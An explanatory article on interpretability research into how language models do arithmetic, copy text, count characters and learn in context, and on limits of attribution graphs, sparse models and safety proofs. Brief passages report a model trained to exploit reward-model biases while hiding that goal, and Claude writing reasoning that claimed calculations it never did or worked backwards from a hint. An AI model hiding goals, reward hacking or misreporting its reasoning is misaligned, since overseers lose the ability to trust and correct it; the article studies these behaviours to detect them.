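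These swaps also help explain some mistakes. Llama answered 82 per cent of the questions about months correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most errors occurred when the answer passed December. Among the questions it got wrong, which included longer intervals such as "twenty months after October", the copied result was still the correct sum in 63 per cent of swaps. Llama had therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

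#### Several circles at once

Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18 represents the sum on six circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a page on a personal website, reports that an independent reproduction found the same periods at the same layer. Goodfire, the interpretability company where the study took place, explains in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the model solves a separate small addition problem on each circle. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle of period 2, and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. The model computes these remainders in parallel, without carrying anything from one circle to another.

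In exact arithmetic, most of the circles would be unnecessary, because a position on the circle of period 100 already determines the last two digits. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise can make them hard to distinguish. The circle of period 2 helps because it puts them on opposite sides. The table gives the cosine scores of several candidate answers when the correct sum is 14, with equal weight on every circle, as in the earlier modular addition example.

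| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.27 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

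Without the circle of period 2, 14's lead over 15 would shrink from 2.94 to 0.94. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle, because every period divides 100. This probably explains why the copied results sometimes came out 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds when it works with months. If so, the copied activations would contain nothing to distinguish 14 from 114.

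#### The neurons in layer 18

Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86 per cent. Both tests left every other layer intact, so the 28 neurons are not a complete adding circuit. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

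The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each circle. Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's circle, with a length that depends on its activation, and the arrows together point to the remainder of the sum. Unlike GPT-J's neurons, Llama's multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. For months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 respond to the starting point through one of these sums and to the interval through the other. The identities for adding angles require this kind of product, so the neurons are a plausible mechanism for the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. For ordinary addition, however, all the neurons respond to both numbers through both sums.

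Feucht and colleagues could also change the answer by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. They did not study subtraction of months or explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and they don't assume that other models work the same way.

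### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues describe a bag of heuristics, whereas the other two groups describe an algorithm based on circles. These accounts disagree less than they seem to. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5, and raises the scores of all answers ending in 5, is a heuristic on its own, but together with neurons for the other last digits it computes the sum modulo 10. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time, so they would have labelled each neuron in such a group as a separate heuristic.

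A group of neurons can be called a modular sum if its members fit together in a way that an arbitrary collection of rules would not. The 28 neurons in Llama meet this condition because members of a group write to the same circle, and their arrows add up to the correct position for many different pairs of numbers. For this part of the computation, modular addition is a shorter and better supported description than a collection of rules.

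Size is harder to represent with circles, which is why 14 and 114 tie. Something else has to supply the hundreds, possibly neurons that respond to ranges such as 150 to 180. Claude's trace has the same division, with an exact path for the last digit and an approximate path for the size. It also contains features for answers that begin with particular digits, which a few waves don't describe well. Language models therefore most likely use circles for the last digits and overlapping ranges for the rest.

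An experiment with larger numbers could test directly whether a neuron represents a range of results or a position on a circle of period 100. If a neuron responds to results between 150 and 180, a neuron on the circle should also respond between 250 and 280, and again every hundred after that, while a neuron for a range should respond only between 150 and 180. Sums of two-digit numbers never exceed 198, so they barely distinguish the two, but GPT-J and the Llama models have single tokens for larger numbers. GPT-J would be a good first choice because both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied it.

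Ablation could also distinguish the accounts. If several neurons contribute arrows to one circle, removing one neuron turns the total by an angle that researchers can calculate beforehand, so they can predict which wrong answer should become more probable. If the neurons instead follow independent rules, researchers can predict only that the right answer should become less probable. The strictest test would replace all the important neurons, first with the written heuristics and then with ideal modular sums and an estimate of size. Researchers would then compare how well each version reproduces the model's answers, including its mistakes.

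Comparing the existing coverage figures can't settle the question because they measure different things. The faithfulness of 0.96 was measured on a circuit that keeps its trained neurons, regardless of their labels. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that formulas preserve three quarters of performance in GPT-J, and Feucht and colleagues' ablations cover one layer of Llama. The account of Claude rests on a close study of a few prompts and leaves part of the computation unexplained.

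The procedure in Llama is better described as an algorithm than as a lookup table or a loose set of rules. It converts words to numbers, adds them using remainders and converts the result back, and it uses the same neurons for several tasks. Its outline could be written in a few lines of code. Unlike column addition, however, it doesn't work for arbitrarily long numbers.

### Long numbers and multiplication

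Llama splits a number with more than three digits into several tokens, so it has to coordinate several smaller sums. In 482,615 + 317,385 = 800,000, the first halves add up to 799 and the second halves to exactly 1,000, so the first token of the answer has to be 800. If the last digit of the second number were 4 instead of 5, the answer would be 799,999. Like the small transformers that added five-digit numbers, the model has to compute whether the second halves produce a carry before it outputs the first token.

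An estimate combined with the last digit identifies the answer only if the estimate is off by less than five, which for a six-digit sum means an accuracy of about one part in 100,000. A rough estimate is therefore no help here, and the model must reliably determine whether the lower half reaches 1,000. *The Shape of Addition* attributes errors in sums of several numbers to this kind of decision. It proposes that the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity, and that internal noise sometimes pushes that quantity across a threshold.

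A transformer's fixed number of layers doesn't by itself prevent it from adding long numbers, because it could in principle work out all the carries at once. A carry passes through a three-digit group only if that group's total is exactly 999. To find out whether a group receives a carry, the model can look for the nearest lower group with a different total and check whether that total is at least 1,000. Training may not produce this method, though, since long sums may be too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn it.

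Multiplication is much harder because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. For 47 × 86, the four single-digit products are 42, 24, 56 and 32. The units column gives 2 and carries 4. The tens column is then 24 + 56 + 4 = 84, which gives 4 and carries 8. The rest is 32 + 8 = 40, so the answer is 4,042. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400 such products, and the middle columns combine up to 20 of them.

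The last digit of a product is still easy to look up from the last digits of its factors, since 7 × 6 always ends in 2. But the rotation method doesn't carry over directly to multiplication, because adding positions on a circle gives a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sign of this when GPT-J multiplied numbers by 1.5. The real activation raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.86 and the helix by only 5.16. Nine general-purpose directions raised it more than the helix did, although the helix had done better than them for addition. Multiplication therefore seems to depend on information about numbers that the helix leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

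### Written steps and code

These limits apply when a model must answer immediately. If it writes out the working first, each new token gets its own forward pass, and the model can read everything it has already written. For 47 × 86, it can write down the four products and then add them column by column. Each step is at most a small lookup or a short sum, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the numbers. The algorithm is then written out in the text, where a person can check it line by line.

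Even a small error rate matters over many steps. If a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it completes 400 steps without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, the figure is 96 per cent. Checking the result and correcting mistakes can raise it further.

Written steps count as the model's method only if the answer depends on them. Anthropic gives examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku where this was and wasn't so. When a problem involved the square root of 0.64, a trace of the model's internal computation included taking the square root of 64, which matched the written reasoning. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the trace showed no evidence of it. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that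 would lead there. Written arithmetic can be tested by changing a carry in the working and letting the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using the carry.

A model that can run Python doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. It only has to copy the two numbers correctly and write the multiplication sign between them, and Python computes the exact product of whole numbers of almost any length. Written steps and code improve a model's answers without the fundamental changes to training and architecture that Nikankin and colleagues thought better arithmetic might require, but the network's underlying weakness remains.

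The scores of 2026 models are hard to compare with older results because leading models now commonly reason at length before they answer, and many can run code. A correct product may therefore come from the weights, the written reasoning or a code interpreter. To measure what a model can compute with its weights alone, researchers have to forbid tools and require an immediate answer, as they did with GPT-J and Llama.

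## How much of a language model has been explained as algorithms

Arithmetic is a favourable place to look for algorithms because every sum follows a short, exact rule. Although most text follows no such rule, researchers have found some short procedures that language models use outside arithmetic, and a few groups have tried to measure how much of a model these findings explain.

### Copying from earlier in the text

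If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" once and later reaches the word "Aunt", a language model will usually continue with "Sally", even if this aunt never appeared in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers can do this.

The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". The second head, called an induction head, works at the later "Aunt". It finds the position that records "Aunt" as the previous token, which is the position of "Sally", and raises that token's score. The second head uses the first head's output, so the procedure needs at least two attention layers.

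Anthropic researchers described induction heads in 2021 in small transformers without MLP layers. The heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models can't have memorised. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form during a short period of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincided.

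An induction head's procedure fits into two lines of code, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. A stored table of likely next words could not replace this procedure, because the word after "Aunt" is "Sally" in one story and "May" in another. In large models, some induction heads also match words that are merely similar, so the two lines describe those heads only roughly.

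### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's internal features influence one another and the answer. In one such graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which then combine with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin".

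The graph describes an approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

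The swap is good evidence that the model uses the middle step. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a shortcut works alongside the two steps, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the kind of approximation behind these graphs on a small logical model with known workings. The approximation sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. This error could create a false shortcut, but it would tend to hide a middle step like Texas rather than invent one.

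Written as code, the procedure would look up the city's state and then the state's capital. The intermediate step saves storage. Suppose a model can answer, for each of 1,000 cities, ten questions about the state it is in. A table that maps cities directly to answers needs 10,000 entries, while the two-step version needs 1,000 for the cities and ten for each of the 50 states, or 1,500 in total. Nearly all of the program's length is still in its tables, because nothing else about Texas implies that its capital is called Austin.

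### Counting characters before a line break

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next line starts. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one already has 43, "telescope" and the space before it will not fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to learn how long each token is.

In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of the current line. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and it uses far fewer dimensions than the more than a hundred needed to give each count its own direction.

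The model represents the line width on a similar curve. To compare the two, an attention head rotates one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with a single circle of P positions, the strength of the match between a count c and a width w is

cos(2π(c + d − w)/P),

where d is the amount of rotation. The match is strongest when exactly d characters remain. Several heads with different rotations together give a good estimate of the space left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the likely next word. It stores the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

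Changing the represented count let Gurnee and colleagues change when the model predicted a line break. Inserting certain characters, such as a pair of @ signs, interfered with the counting heads and disrupted the prediction. The model follows a short algorithm in outline, adding up the lengths, subtracting from the width and comparing. But the individual steps rely on fitted curves instead of exact operations, as in the networks that add with circles.

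### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2022 several groups proposed that the forward pass runs gradient descent, the standard training method, on those examples.

The idea is easiest to see for a linear task. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, and the model has to predict y for a new x. A simple linear predictor outputs wx and starts with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with step size η, gives

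w = η Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for x is η Σᵢ (xᵢx)yᵢ.

An attention head can compute the same sum if it omits the usual step of making its attention weights positive and scaling them to add up to one. It multiplies each yᵢ by the product of xᵢ and the new x, then adds the results. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow y = 2x, a step size of 0.1 gives w = 1 after the first layer and leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer can take another step on those errors, which raises w to 1.5, and a third raises it to 1.75.

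Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified transformers on many random linear problems. The predictions of a one-layer network closely matched those of one step of gradient descent. The match is less clear for deeper networks. In 2023 Deqing Fu and colleagues found that the error fell faster from layer to layer than it would under gradient descent, and more like it would under Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

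The evidence is much weaker for pretrained language models, which learn from ordinary text and use normal attention. Gradient descent on all the examples at once ignores their order, because the sum in the formula is the same in any order, but language models are often sensitive to it. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. They found that the order of the examples affected the two processes differently, and that the two changed the probabilities of possible answers in different ways. A more complicated optimisation method might fit better, but researchers would have to specify it before they could test it. Transformers can run gradient descent in a forward pass, and small ones trained for the purpose do something close to it, but nobody has shown that large language models learn from prompts this way.

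### What the attribution graphs leave out

These cases are among the more successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the final rhyme active before the line began in about half of the poems, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme in those poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the features.

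Part of the problem is that the graphs come from an approximation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained set of features that each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For an 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5 per cent. When the features completely replaced that smaller model's MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily.

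To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to answer that follows paths without any error nodes. In one example graph, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61.

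The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80 per cent of the input to every node is free of errors, 64 per cent of the influence is still free of errors after two steps and 41 per cent after four. The method is therefore least complete for long chains of steps, such as those that would make up a complicated algorithm.

#### Attention and mechanism

The graphs also treat attention patterns as given. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, so it leaves out the induction procedure. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer B to a feature active just after option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

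*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tries to make attention easier to trace by training GPT-2 further to use fewer connections between positions. Accounting for 90 per cent of the influence between features required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the sparse model than in the original. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

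Even a transcoder with no error could be misleading, because it might produce the right activations by the wrong method, as Olah warned in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues tested for this problem by making the same small changes to the original model and to its approximation. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

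Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared the method's results with an earlier explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder's features were clearly relevant, but some promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Either the features split the computation differently from the neurons, or they can only be understood in combination.

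#### Higher scores in 2026

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a modest improvement in coverage. Its method lets a transcoder distribute a fixed number of active features across layers as needed, instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. Another of the four designs compared had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active features. A score can therefore improve simply because the explanation includes more features. The estimate that a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight dates from March 2025, and a higher replacement score doesn't show how many more prompts people could now understand.

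### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to read, instead of approximating a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

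They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic method searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Another circuit, which has the same arrangement as an induction head, tracks whether a variable contains text or a set of items. It first attaches the variable's name to the value that follows it. When the name appears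 again, the circuit finds the matching position and copies the type from there.

#### A short procedure that makes mistakes

The model also has to predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. An exact algorithm would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The circuit instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and all other tokens contribute 0, the average for two opening brackets falls from 0.2 over ten tokens to 0.05 over 40.

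Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it add a second closing bracket by placing unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. These predictions held for the complete model, not just the isolated circuit, and the long-list failure also occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting specific new mistakes is stronger evidence for the explanation than finding a small circuit alone. The mistakes also show that a network's procedure can be short and readable without being the correct algorithm for the task.

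#### The cost of sparsity

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model.

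They also interpreted only three tasks by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, the main components have 283 connections, and parts that the simple account leaves out add another 1,217.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's real computations. This can happen because the search method looks for any small set of parts that can perform the task, and the complete model may not use those parts in the same way. Gao and colleagues showed that removing the circuits from the complete model badly damages its performance. The parts are therefore necessary, but this result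 doesn't confirm every step of the explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured coverage without choosing tasks first. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule, as Python code, for when the weight matters, for example only after words such as "called" or "shouted". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent.

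Rules that were reliable on new text existed for 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most non-zero weights still have no short description of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

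### Whether the rest consists of programs

These figures leave most of a language model unexplained. According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, the unexplained part also consists largely of programs built from simple, reusable parts, and it looks illegible because the tools for interpreting it are poor. The hypothesis is inspired by an idealised learning method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out in full, but training might find short programs by other means.

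Supporters point to cases where a network stopped relying on memorised answers and learned a general method, as in modular addition. They also note that trained networks reuse their parts. In an image network, for example, the same edge detectors help recognise wheels, faces and buildings. Such reuse is typical of programs and could explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's 2017 study of a microprocessor shows how tools can fail even on a system that has a readable design. They applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the chip while it ran three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out small general operations that one game happens to need, but a researcher could mistake them for "Donkey Kong transistors" devoted to that game.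 The methods found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

The analogy shows that failure to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't show that a program exists, because engineers designed the chip in separate modules, whereas nobody designed a network's weights. Critics also object that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If researchers count every deciphered circuit as support and blame every failure on their tools, no result can count against it. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify how short the programs are and how accurately they reproduce the network.

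One way to test whether a model runs a short program or relies on a collection of special cases is to measure how quickly an explanation grows as it becomes more accurate. A short program should reach high accuracy at a modest length, whereas a collection of special cases would need many more rules for each improvement. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues used to explain how a model completes an acronym, the completeness score was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.87 with 236. The unexplained share fell by slightly more than half while the graph became over four times as large, which looks more like a long list of special cases. But this is only one prompt, and several similar nodes might represent a single step, in which case a better method could combine them.

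#### Facts and usage

Much of the information in a language model may have no short description. Suppose a model has stored a million unrelated facts, and each answer is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Each fact then takes about ten bits to specify, so any program that reproduces them all needs about ten million bits. Supporters of the view that models learn algorithms can reply that these facts could be stored in a database, separate from a much shorter program for reasoning with them. A model's path from Dallas to Austin has roughly this form, with two large tables and a short rule for combining them.

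That reply works only if a model's facts can be separated from its procedures. Seth Herd objected to the idea of a compact algorithm for planning on the grounds that the search itself is short but depends on estimates from a large network. Facts and procedures may be similarly hard to separate in ordinary word choice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active in all of them. Larger transcoders tended to give even more specific features. The method can split one concept into many features, which might explain these results, or the model might really use many local rules.

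Lindsey and colleagues also found several mechanisms at work in almost every prompt. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one path leads from the player to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Each path is easy to describe, but a complete account would have to cover a great many paths and explain how they combine. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

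Even if short programs exist, finding them could be very difficult. A program that repeats a few lines many times becomes a large circuit when a network spreads the repetitions across its layers, and training doesn't force the copies to stay identical. Mathematicians also know little about what small circuits can do. They have not proved that any explicit problem with easily checked solutions needs a general logic circuit much larger than a small multiple of its input size. So researchers who see no short method for a task can't conclude that the network has none.

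### Laws of training without circuits

Some researchers hope to explain neural networks without working out their individual procedures. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. They compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. They hope to predict average properties of a network, much as a physicist can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following each molecule.

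Mathematicians can solve some cases exactly, such as networks without nonlinear steps, and networks become simpler to analyze when they are infinitely wide. Some laws also hold across many networks. One concerns the curvature of the error, or how sharply the error curves upward around the current weights. If the error is a parabola with curvature s, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηs|. The distance shrinks only if s is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. In real networks trained with gradients computed on all the training data, the curvature often rises close to this limit and stays there, whatever the network is learning.

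Simon and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is complexity, not lack of access, since researchers can record every weight and activation during training. They want the theory to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should cover the training process, internal representations and final weights, but they don't expect it to describe every detail.

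A law about curvature can't show whether a network adds by carrying digits or by using circles. But learning mechanics could bear on the program-synthesis hypothesis, which is a claim about inductive bias. If theorists could show which functions training tends to produce, and measure how simple those functions are, they could predict when a network would learn a short procedure and when it would memorise. Simon and colleagues expect the two fields to support each other. They also emphasise average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, so their theory would be more useful for predicting a model's typical error than for ruling out a rare, dangerous one.

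### What a proof would need

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical proofs that they meet safety requirements. A neural network would first learn to perform a task. Other AI systems would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code and search for a proof that the code meets a written specification. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a short, trusted program could check it. In a simple example of the first steps, researchers automatically converted small networks into Python programs, including a verified one for binary addition.

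If people run the extracted code instead of the network, the code only has to perform the task well enough. It doesn't matter whether the network worked the same way, or that one network has many possible explanations, because the proof covers the code. If people keep running the network, they also need a proof that it behaves almost the same as the code. Such proofs have so far been weak or required a lot of computation, even for tiny transformers.

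Both versions need a precise specification. This is easy to write for addition, but nobody has a formula that separates acceptable answers from harmful ones for a request such as "give helpful medical advice". A compact program for such a task might be easier to inspect than the network, but it would still be unclear what to prove about it. Verifying a narrow property may be more realistic, for example that a program never sends data outside a certain computer.

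Without a compact program, people must rely on tests or on bounds derived from the weights. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests. Even then, the result applies only to inputs that resemble the tests. A physicist can often keep a fitted potential within the range of its data, but a public chatbot receives whatever its users write, including prompts designed to make it fail.

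Partial explanations can improve the tests. Gao and colleagues used the account of the bracket circuit to choose which unusual inputs to try. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The trained model had learned to keep this goal secret. One feature for the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues in the usual chat format, but in only one of the 100 without that format. Several other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues with the format and in at most 3 per cent of the texts without it. The model had a habit of adding a rhyme about the task after writing a poem. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of such a rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent.

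This is useful evidence about a hidden goal, and finding it didn't require reducing the whole model to a short program. However, the researchers already knew which goal to look for, and suppressing the features did not eliminate the behaviour. The method can also fail on the inputs that matter most for safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings. They could not trace how the model had recognised the request, because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.
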